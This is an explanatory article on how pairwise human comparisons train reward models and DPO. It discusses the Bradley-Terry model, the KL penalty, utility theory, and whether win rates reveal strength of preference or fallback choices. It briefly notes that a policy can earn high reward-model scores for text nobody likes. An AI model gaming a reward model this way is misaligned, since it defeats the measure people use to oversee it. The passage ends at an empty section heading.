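# Strength of preference and second choices in human feedback for training AI

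## What a pairwise comparison records and how a reward model learns from it

Strength of preference is how much better one option is than another for a given person. A fallback choice is what that person would take if the preferred option were unavailable, which may be nothing. Economists, psychologists and voting researchers have long studied both. These ideas matter in artificial intelligence because developers commonly train language models on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers. The pick records which answer the person preferred, but not how strongly they preferred it or what they would have chosen if it were unavailable.

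A language model takes a prompt, the text a user has typed, and generates a reply. It could generate many different replies to the same prompt, some far more probable than others, and researchers call this distribution of probabilities the model's policy. Training changes the policy, making some replies more likely and others less likely. Annotators are the people who judge replies to produce training data.

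Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure medicine, and the model could give any of three replies. Reply A is correct and thorough, explaining the reasons for caution and advising the user to check with a pharmacist. Reply B is also correct but only one sentence long. Reply C is wrong and dangerous because it says any dose is fine.

### From judgements to a trained model

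The standard way to turn human judgements into a better policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained the model to imitate examples of good replies to about 13,000 prompts. Next, for each of 33,000 prompts, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine of the model's replies from best to worst. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (four replies make six pairs, nine make 36) and used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a numerical score. Finally, the policy generated replies to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them without any human judgement, and a reinforcement learning algorithm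 made high-scoring replies more probable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Both routes are in use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used DPO on a fixed dataset and then again on fresh replies, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) used reinforcement learning against a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now just one part of "post-training", the set of methods that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The judge can also be another AI model. GPT-4.1 picked the winning reply in 125,000 of the pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). These pairs have the same form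 as pairs judged by people and leave out the same information.

### Why comparisons and not scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. This became the usual reason given for collecting comparisons. The annotators in that study compared video clips rather than text. Each clip showed one or two seconds of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and a typical pair took three to five seconds to judge.

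Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons make better training material than scores when human inconsistency is removed, by having a program supply the true scores. On the robot tasks, a model that predicted comparisons did much better than one that predicted scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore rested partly on human inconsistency and partly on comparisons being easier to fit. The researchers did not find that the size of a difference is unimportant, and they noted that on the robot tasks the relative size of rewards matters to learning.

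Comparisons also suit language because judging two poems is much easier than writing one. But the typical record leaves out most of the judgement. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes it as a triplet of the prompt, the reply that won and the reply that lost. Some annotators use finer scales, with up to eight steps from "A is far better" to "B is far better". According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the subject, almost everyone reduces these ratings to a winner and a loser before training.

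### How picks become scores

To get from winners and losers to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. Then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. (Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives the second form.) Only the difference between the two scores enters. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one will defeat the other.

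| Score gap | Predicted win rate | Odds of winning | Loss if the higher-scored reply won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 | 0.007 |

Each extra point in the score gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. As the gap widens, the win rate rises by smaller amounts because it can't exceed 100%. Going from a gap of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7.

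The last column is the quantity that training pushes down. For each record the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser, and large when it scores the loser well above the winner. For example, if the loser leads by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss across the records. This is logistic regression on differences in score.

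The size of the gap between two scores comes from how often annotators agree on the winner, since each annotator reports only a pick. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and a share p of them pick A. If d is A's score minus B's, the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when the predicted win rate, σ(d), equals the observed rate, p. If 88 of the 100 annotators pick A, that happens at a gap of about 2.

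If all 100 annotators pick A, the loss keeps shrinking however wide the gap between the two scores becomes. The same is true of a pair judged only once, since its observed win rate is also 100%. The gap stays limited because the reward model uses the same parameters to score a huge number of other replies, so a pick in one pair offsets a contrary pick in a similar pair. Lambert notes that developers also tend to stop after a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The learned gap between A and B is therefore partly extrapolated from other people's picks between other replies.

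Real picks may not follow the formula either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when they don't, training still finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the observed win rates, with more weight on pairs compared more often. Those predictions can still be rather far from the observed rates. For example, if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by 70% to 30% each time, and each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal and the model predicts an even split for every pair.

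The formula also uses one set of scores for everybody. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this assumes all annotators share the same preferences, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Scores without a zero point

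Suppose training gives the ibuprofen replies the scores 2 for A, 1 for B and −3 for C. Adding 100 to each gives 102, 101 and 97. The gap between A and B is still 1 and the gap between A and C is still 5, so every predicted win rate and the loss on every record stay the same. This means we couldn't determine which set of scores is right from any number of comparisons.

The constant can differ between prompts, since annotators only compare replies to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward models as equivalent if they differ only by such a per-prompt amount. Rescaling the scores, however, changes the predictions. If every gap doubles, a predicted win rate of 73% becomes 88%, a difference we can test against the data. So under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the data determine the size of the gaps between scores for the same prompt, but not the zero point, which can be different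 for every prompt.

Developers choose the zero point of a reward model's scores for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written example replies averaged 0. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make a positive score mean "good" or a negative one mean "bad". *Rufus-Air* reports that its reward model gave high positive scores to both replies in the pairs of one public dataset. If a model has learned only from comparisons, such scores can't establish that anyone found both replies acceptable.

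### What the policy does with the scores

Once the reward model is ready, one could simply train the policy to get the highest score possible. In practice this goes wrong, because the reward model is a rough guide that has seen only certain kinds of reply. A policy that strays far from those can collect high scores for text that nobody would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point, and maximise

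average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of the logarithm of π(reply) / π₀(reply) over replies generated by π, and it is zero if the policy has not changed. The number β sets how strongly moving away from π₀ is penalized. The penalty also helps to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

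This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(reply) × exp(r(reply) / β). (A constant added to every score multiplies all of these by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to 1, so the missing zero does no harm here.) Say the starting policy gives A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%, with scores of 2, 1 and −3:

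| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| β = 5 | 28% | 57% | 15% |
| β = 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.5% |
| β = 0.5 | 75% | 25% | under 0.01% |

With a heavy penalty, the dangerous reply still appears about one time in seven. With a lighter one, it almost never appears, while B remains common because it scores only a point below A. How often each reply appears depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as on the order of the replies.

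DPO comes from running the same solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy: r(reply) equals β log(π(reply) / π₀(reply)) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Since only differences matter, that term cancels, and the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β log[π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π₀(loser)]).

Training with DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and makes the largest updates on the pairs that the policy gets most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a reinforcement learning method. DPO is much simpler to run, but it relies on the same triplets and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can't recover information that the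 triplets lack.

### The two missing things

An annotator picks A over B, then A over C. The log records "A beats B" and "A beats C" in the same form and with equal weight, even though B is only a shorter answer to the ibuprofen question, while C could harm the person who asked it.

That difference is strength of preference, though what it consists of is in dispute. The policy needs it, as the table above suggests. If the reward model had scored C just one point below A, level with B, the policy trained at β = 1 would give the dangerous reply 22% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the five-point gap. Win rates over many annotators might supply the right gap, but whether they measure strength at all is a separate question. If practically everyone picks A over B and A over C, the two win rates will be almost the same, so they can hardly be used to distinguish the two cases.

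If A is unavailable, perhaps because the model doesn't know enough to write it, the same person would accept B. If C were the only reply left, they would prefer a refusal that told them to ask a pharmacist. The two lines in the log don't record these fallback choices. A third comparison, of B with C, would put the three replies in order, as would a full ranking like those the InstructGPT annotators made. But a person who ranks the replies A, B, C might accept all three or only A. To place the refusal in that order, an annotator has to be shown it as an option or say which replies are worse than no reply.

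## What it means to prefer one thing more strongly than another

To say how strongly someone prefers one reply to another, we need something to measure the preference against, and the simplest thing is another preference. The basic statement therefore involves four options: this person prefers w to x more than they prefer y to z. Strength of preference has an exact meaning if we can give every option a number u, which economists call its utility, such that

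u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z)

holds exactly when the person's preference for w over x is at least as strong as their preference for y over z. The strength of the first preference is then u(w) − u(x). All of this concerns one person. Whether one person's gap is bigger than another person's is a further question, which the definition leaves open.

### Order, gaps and scales

An ordinal scale shows only the order of things, while an interval scale also shows the relative size of the gaps between them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses temperature as the example in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so the second temperature is "twice as hot" only on the Celsius scale. But the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30 on both scales.

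We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine change. The facts that an interval scale records are the ones that stay true after every such change. The three ibuprofen replies have scores of 2 for A (thorough), 1 for B (correct but brief) and −3 for C (dangerous).

| Statement | Scores 2, 1, −3 | Multiplied by 10, plus 50: 70, 60, 20 | Same order only: 10, 1, 0 |
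|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | true | true | true |
| A over C is a bigger step than A over B | true | true | true |
| B over C is a bigger step than A over B | true | true | false |
| B over C is four times the step of A over B | true | true | false |
| A is twice as good as B | true | false | false |
| C is below zero | true | false | false |

Strength of preference needs an interval scale but no zero point, so the missing zero in Bradley-Terry scores is no obstacle to measuring it.

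The second row of the table compares two gaps, yet it still holds when we keep only the order. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, explains why. The gap between A and C contains the gap between A and B, and no order-preserving change of numbers can make the part bigger than the whole. When two gaps lie side by side or partly overlap, the order doesn't settle which is bigger. There are six ways to rank four replies so that w beats x and y beats z, and one gap contains the other in only two of them. So a full ranking carries some information about strength, but we can't use it to tell whether the gap between B and C is bigger than the gap between A and B.

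What fact about a person could make one gap four times as large as the other, rather than one-ninth as large, as in the last column?

### Choosing between gambles

Suppose someone prefers reply A to B and B to C, and can choose either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. They will probably gamble if p is close to 1 and take B if it is close to 0. If they are indifferent when p is 80%, then B has the same utility as the gamble. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are conventions, so we can set u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so u(B) = 0.8. The difference in utility between B and C is therefore 0.8, four times the difference of 0.2 between A and B.

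John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published this method in the 1940s, rediscovering an idea that Frank Ramsey had in 1926. They proved that it yields a utility scale, unique except for its zero and unit, for anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions. As Schwarz lists them, the person must be able to rank any two gambles (completeness), and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two gambles must not change which one they prefer (independence). Only the final probabilities may matter, however many coin tosses produce them (reduction). And if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be better than B and another must be worse (continuity). A person who would refuse any chance of the dangerous reply, however small, breaks the continuity condition, so the method can't give them a number.

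The main objection is that people's choices between gambles also depend on how they feel about risk. Suppose someone says that C, B and A are evenly spaced, but dislikes gambling and won't give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C unless the chance of A is at least 80%. The method would still make the gap between C and B four times the gap between B and A. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) explain in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that the scale is unique only if we insist that a gamble's value is the average of the values of its outcomes. The exponential of that average would rank all the gambles in the same order, so we don't have to interpret the gaps as strengths of preference to explain the ranking. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, distinguish lottery utility from a measure of preference differences and work out when the two coincide.

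The method is also hard to use. In the 1950s Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel wanted to run it with a 50–50 event, but their subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails, or odd numbers to even ones, so they used a die engraved with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. They offered gains and losses of a few cents. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the data didn't settle whether people follow the theory.

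The objection that lottery utilities mix strength of preference with caution about risk may matter less for training a language model than it does in economics, because a policy is a gamble over replies. A developer who wants to know which gambles users would accept can still use lottery utilities.

### Comparing the steps directly

We could also ask a person directly whether the step from B up to A is bigger than the step from C up to B. To get numbers from the answers, we count steps of equal size, as one measures a length by laying identical rods end to end. Suppose we write three more replies that fit between C and B, each a little better than the last. If the person judges that each of the four steps from C up to B is the same size as the step from B to A, then their preference for B over C is four times as strong as their preference for A over B.

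For this to work, the answers must be consistent. If A over B is at least as big a step as D over E, and B over C is at least as big as E over F, then A over C must be at least as big as D over F. The economist Paul Samuelson called this restriction arbitrary in 1938. Baccelli replies that the comparisons of steps that follow from a plain ranking already obey it. Only the requirement that the person be able to compare every pair of steps, including adjacent ones, goes beyond a ranking.

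The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had noticed in 1909 that consumers might be able to compare steps in this way, but he dismissed such comparisons as too imprecise for science. After Oskar Lange revived the idea in 1934, R. G. D. Allen made what became the standard objection, that the assumption "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice", so we would have to rely on people's reports about their own minds.

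In 1955, Suppes and Muriel Winet tried to explain what it means to prefer one thing more strongly than another with an example about household appliances. A woman owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and may swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she makes the first swap, that is evidence that it is the bigger improvement for her. The same test would work for a user who has poor replies to two questions and may exchange one for a better reply. But Baccelli and Mongin point out that people who can keep what they have will reveal only the sizes of improvements. To compare two changes for the worse, an experimenter has to force a swap, and such choices may be less reliable evidence. In 1965, Suppes and Duncan Luce knew of no experiment that had tried the method.

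### Paying for the difference

Suppes and Winet also suggested measuring each step by what a person would give up for it, in money or work. If someone would pay $4 to replace C with B and $1 to replace B with A, the ratio is again four to one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, applied this to language models by asking annotators what they would pay for a better reply.

The calculation assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility however many dollars the person already has. It also assumes that the person values money the same way whichever reply they get, and that some exact sum would make up for each difference between replies.

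Dollars usually matter less to people who have more of them. Suppose the value of money follows its logarithm, a common assumption, and two people get the same benefit from a better reply, worth 1% of what each has. The person with $100 would pay $1 for it, and the person with $5,000 would pay $50. Payments can also misrepresent the strength of one person's preferences when the sums are large. Someone with $100 might be offered two improvements, one four times as big as the other (0.5 and 2 on the logarithmic scale). They would pay $39 for the smaller and $86 for the larger, which is only 2.2 times as much. When the sums are small compared with what a person has, the ratio of payments is close to the ratio of the improvements.

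### The ordinalist objection

Allen's complaint was part of a wider movement called ordinalism. Pareto had argued that social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In the 1930s John Hicks and Allen went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wanted to exclude cardinal utility to rid economics of the psychology of pleasure. They had a good technical argument, which was that economists could derive the theory of consumer demand from a ranking of baskets of goods without assuming anything more. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) drew the conclusion most bluntly, writing that the valuations behind prices are "arrangements in a certain order" and not quantities.

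Baccelli and Mongin identify three claims in ordinalism: that utility numbers merely represent preferences, that a preference is merely a disposition to rank options, and that choices reveal only this ranking. A person can accept the first and still think that a preference is more than a ranking. The success of demand theory is compatible with this view, since it shows only that we can explain what people buy without knowing how strongly they want it.

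Ramsey's and von Neumann's work is a reply to the claim about choices, because a choice between gambles is still a choice. Suppes thought choices were the better evidence but saw nothing wrong with using introspection too. Schwarz adds that ordinalism drew on positivism, the doctrine that a statement is meaningless if nobody could verify or falsify it. Philosophers have since largely abandoned positivism, partly because even good scientific statements often have observable consequences only when combined with other assumptions. But Schwarz agrees with the ordinalists that anyone who says an option has a utility of 5 still has to explain which facts about the person make that number correct.

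Other economists thought ordinalism left out what they wanted to study. Robbins had praised it for using Occam's razor, the principle of assuming no more than one needs, to remove the last traces of pleasure-psychology from economics. Pearce (2022), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, repeats an argument from 1995 that to remove experience from a model of social welfare is "to kill the subject by cutting out its heart". This argument gives a reason to want a measure of strength, but it doesn't show that such a measure is possible.

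A single error-free pick between two replies reveals which one a person prefers but not how strongly, so the ordinalists were right about the records that developers usually collect. If they meant that no choice can reveal strength of preference, they were wrong, because choices involving gambles, swaps or payments can. Each of these methods relies on an assumption about how people choose, however, and the three may give different answers for the same person.

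### Confidence, consistency, agreement and importance

Strength of preference is easy to confuse with other quantities that often accompany it, such as the annotator's confidence about which reply is better. Suppose two replies recommend different doses of a drug, and the annotator is 60% sure that the first is right and 40% sure that the second is. If the right dose is 10 points better than the wrong one, the first reply is better by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. The same annotator may be certain that a reply without a typo is 1 point better than the same reply with one. The preference about the doses is then stronger, even though the annotator holds it with much less confidence. The first dose could also reasonably be rated as 2 points better, given what the annotator knows, or 10 points better, if it is in fact right, so anyone who asks for ratings of strength has to say which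 they want.

The typo is a hard case for consistency as well. A person shown that pair a hundred times would probably pick the version without the typo nearly every time. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the same person would be just as consistent in picking accurate health information over dangerous advice, where far more is at stake.

Agreement among annotators can be low even when they all have strong preferences. If half want a reply that defends abortion rights and half want one that opposes them, the vote splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use agreement as a clue to strength of preference but warn that such clues are noisy and affected by other factors.

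The importance of a prompt is different from the strength of a preference between its replies. A question about chest pain is very important, but if both replies tell the user to call an ambulance and differ only in a comma, hardly anyone would strongly prefer one. Importance does limit how large the gaps between replies can get, and it affects how we should compare gaps from different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if someone's preferences between whole models satisfy the usual conditions for lottery utility, we can add any constant to each prompt's scores, but must use the same unit for all prompts. A 3-point gap on the chest-pain prompt then counts as much as a 3-point gap on a request for a limerick. The gaps already include each prompt's importance, so weighting them by importance would count it twice. If annotators instead rate every prompt on its own scale from "slightly better"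 to "much better", a 3 may stand for very different amounts on different prompts.

### When order is enough

If a model has to answer one prompt and can produce any of the candidate replies, it should give the best one, and a ranking is enough to find it. The size of the gaps between replies makes no difference. Kaufmann and colleagues note that strength can still help with learning the ranking. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, we can infer without asking that they prefer B to C.

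Order is no longer enough when the outcome is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an AI system that must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. In the ibuprofen case, suppose the model can attempt the thorough reply A, but with probability q the attempt goes wrong and produces the dangerous reply C. It could also give the short reply B, which it never gets wrong. If we judge by average utility, the attempt is worthwhile when

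(1 − q) × u(A) + q × u(C) > u(B),

which rearranges to

q < (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

The right-hand side is a ratio of two gaps, so it stays the same under any positive affine change of scale. But it depends heavily on how bad C is. Here A scores 2 and B scores 1 throughout:

| Score of C | B over C, as a multiple of A over B | Attempt A if the chance of C is below | Average score of the attempt at a 5% chance | Better choice at a 5% chance |
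|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 20% | 1.75 | Attempt A |
| −19 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.95 | Give B |
| −99 | 100 | 1.0% | −3.05 | Give B |

An annotator with any of these three sets of utilities would pick A over B, A over C and B over C, yet the acceptable risk of giving a user dangerous advice varies from one in five to one in a hundred. This kind of choice arises all the time with language models, because they usually draw their replies at random.

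Strength of preference also matters when improving the reply to one prompt makes the reply to another worse. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a second model has slightly better spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but its improvements total 0.4, compared with 100 for the first.

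They also prove that no training method can reliably avoid this mistake if it uses only the order of replies. For example, two developers might agree about which reply is better on each of two prompts but disagree about which prompt matters more. If one model is better on the first prompt and another is better on the second, the developers will want different models. But their comparison data will be identical, so any such method will select the same model for both, and one developer will get the wrong one, however many comparisons they collect. The proof assumes that every pick reports the order without error, so it doesn't rule out learning something about strength from how often people's picks vary.

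Such trade-offs happen in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell.

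## Whether win rates can reveal strength

People don't always pick the same reply when they see the same pair twice. If they change their minds more often when the replies are close in quality, then a reply's win rate is evidence of how much better it is. We could then estimate strength of preference from many ordinary comparisons, even though no single comparison records it. Anyone who trains a policy on Bradley-Terry scores relies on an assumption like this, because the size of the score gaps affects how often the policy gives each reply.

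### The case for reading strength from scores

The idea is older than language models. Since the 19th century, psychologists have built scales of sensation by counting how often people notice the difference between two stimuli. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, applied the method to preferences. Write P(a, b) for the probability that a person picks a over b. They looked for a utility u such that

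P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The inequality on the right can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). So if such a utility exists, then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d) whenever P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d). Davidson and Marschak proved that for a finely graded set of options, this condition also guarantees that such a utility exists, and that the utility is unique except for its zero and unit. This gives an interval scale from ordinary choices, without gambles or payments.

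To apply this reasoning to a reward model, we need four claims:

- People pick the worse reply more often when the two replies are close.
- The win rate depends only on the size of the gap, and the same logistic curve connects the two for every pair and every prompt.
- When different annotators disagree, they are making the same kind of error as one annotator who changes their mind.
- Training recovers the win rates from the data.

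If all four are true, a score gap of 2 stands for a preference twice as strong as a gap of 1.

### Whether people err more on close calls

There is a little direct evidence that win rates can reveal strength of preference. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to their own past ChatGPT queries. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 pairs (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

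The difference is in the direction that would support the argument, but if strength had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in six. That calculation also treats the 75 judgements as independent, although they came from only ten people. People failed to repeat about a quarter even of their "much better" judgements.

Some errors don't depend on how close the two replies are in quality. Suppose annotators click at random on 54% of comparisons and pick the better reply on the other 46%. The better reply then wins 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), whether it is slightly or vastly better.

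### A typo and a medical error

The claim that win rates depend only on the size of the gap is harder to defend. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one correction fixes an obvious typo and the other fixes dangerous medical advice. Annotators would pick the corrected reply nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would give the two corrections about the same score gap. If a developer could make only one of them, the scores would provide no reason to choose the medical one.

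We can see what has gone wrong by adding one quantity to the formula. Let s be the typical size of an annotator's error when judging a particular pair, so that

P(A beats B) = σ((u(A) − u(B)) / s).

The win rate then depends on the gap divided by s. Here are three corrections with made-up utilities:

| Correction | Gap in utility | Typical error, s | Win rate | Bradley-Terry score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
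| An obvious typo | 1 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 5 |
| An obvious medical error | 100 | 20 | 99.3% | 5 |
| A medical error that few annotators would notice | 100 | 100 | 73% | 1 |

In the last row, the correction matters a hundred times as much as the typo but gets a fifth of the score gap. A win rate measures how easily people can tell which reply is better. This is often easier when one reply is much better, but an unimportant difference can be obvious and an important one hard to see.

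Davidson and Marschak recognized part of this problem. Their definition would make the gap between 5 and 6 cents equal to the gap between nothing and thousands of dollars, because a person will always take the larger amount. They called this "intuitively absurd", and quoted an adage from the psychology of perception that differences people notice equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". Their theory therefore covers only sets of options in which no choice is certain. But a win rate of 99.3% is just short of certainty, so this restriction wouldn't exclude any row of the table.

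A defender could suggest writing a series of replies between the dangerous advice and the accurate advice, each a little better than the last, so that annotators sometimes disagree about each step, and then adding up the gaps. Correcting the medical advice would probably take many more steps than correcting the typo. This is better than estimating the gap from one lopsided win rate, and Davidson and Marschak's proof relies on something similar, since it assumes that an option exists halfway between any two others. But it's hard to think of a reply halfway between a misspelled word and the correct spelling. The sum would also still count noticeable steps, so it would measure strength of preference only if equally noticeable steps mattered equally.

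### One comparison per pair

Even if win rates did measure strength, developers would need to know them. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain just one comparison of any two replies. From a single pick, developers can't tell whether the winner would have won 55 or 99 times out of 100.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is one exception, with 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of replies. But 25 is still a small sample. If 22 of the 25 annotators pick A, the observed win rate is 88%, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. The true win rate could quite easily be anywhere from 70% to 96%, which corresponds to gaps from 0.8 to 3.1.

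For most pairs, the score gap comes from what the reward model has learned from other pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues give the best account of why this might work. The Bradley-Terry loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimizes its expected loss by predicting the true probabilities. Neural networks also tend to give similar scores to similar replies. Suppose 100 different prompts ask about drug safety, each with one reply that mentions a pharmacist and one that doesn't, and annotators prefer the reply that mentions a pharmacist for 88 of the prompts. The network can learn that mentioning a pharmacist is worth about 2 points, even though nobody judged any pair twice.

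Kaufmann and colleagues tested this by training a Bradley-Terry model on choices made by simulated annotators. Each item had 20 random attributes, and a randomly chosen neural network served as the true utility function. The sizes of the learned utility gaps correlated reliably, though imperfectly, with the sizes of the true ones.

This held even when the simulated annotators never made a mistake. In that version, the information about strength can't have come from error rates, so it must have come from the order of many items, together with the network's tendency to score similar items alike. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that Bradley-Terry scores carry some information about strength, but it weakens the usual explanation for it. When the simulated annotators did make mistakes, their errors followed one rule for all pairs, so the typo problem couldn't arise.

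Kaufmann and colleagues also argue that RLHF would struggle to produce good policies if the learned gaps were arbitrary. This seems right, but rough gaps might be enough for the success developers have had. The researchers say that strength learned this way can be weak and noisy. They add that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

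### Picks that nobody contradicts

For a pair judged only once, the loss keeps shrinking as the score gap widens, and only opposite choices on similar pairs limit the gap. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that this happens even when the annotator barely prefers the winner. If a pair is unlike anything else in the data, the gap depends on how long training continues. If we start with a gap of 0, adjust nothing else, and increase it at each step by the size of the loss's slope, it reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps and 6.9 after 1,000. The extra 2.3 points come from longer training and have nothing to do with the annotator.

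*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), building on work by Azar and colleagues, considers a reply that always loses to another. The gap between the two replies' Bradley-Terry rewards is then infinite, and the optimal policy under DPO gives the losing reply a probability of zero, however heavy the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

In the ibuprofen example, the short but correct reply B had a probability of 57% under a heavy penalty (β = 5) when it scored one point below A. But if every annotator picks A over B, the probability of B falls to zero at any β, just as it does for the dangerous reply C. The DPO loss also depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's. Both probabilities can therefore fall while the loss decreases, and a policy can reach the lowest possible loss while almost always giving replies that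 never appeared in the data.

### When the formula doesn't fit

When picks don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, even the best-fitting scores give wrong predictions. Pukdee and colleagues measured the error in simulated comparisons. One dataset followed the formula, and they altered the other to break the formula while keeping the same best-fitting scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the data that followed the formula and 6.6 for the data that didn't. The two models had learned practically the same scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores could not have detected the larger error.

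A larger network doesn't solve this problem. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that for any three replies, the score gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero, because we return to the score we started from. Real win rates needn't obey this rule, even when they put the replies in a consistent order.

The careless annotators described earlier, for example, pick A over B, B over C and A over C, each 73% of the time. A win rate of 73% corresponds to a gap of 1, so the gap between A and C should be 1 based on the direct comparison, but 2 based on adding the other two gaps. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores place A about 0.69 above B, and B about 0.69 above C. The model then predicts win rates of 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. It makes A's lead over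 C twice its lead over B, although annotators picked A equally often in both comparisons.

A good fit wouldn't settle the matter either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that data follow the Bradley-Terry formula whenever, for each prompt, the winning and losing replies come from two separate distributions and are drawn independently. The score of a reply is then

r(reply) = log(frequency among winners / frequency among losers).

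A developer can produce such data on purpose, by taking every winner from a good model and every loser from a poor one. Suppose there are only two possible replies, one with a typo and one without. The good model gives the clean reply 99% of the time and the poor model 1% of the time. The data will fit the formula perfectly, with a gap of 9.2 between the two replies. But nobody has expressed a preference, and the gap reflects only how often each model makes the typo.

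Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the formula may be unsuitable when someone made the winning reply by editing the losing one. Pairs that differ by a corrected typo or a corrected medical error are often made this way.

### The impossibility theorem

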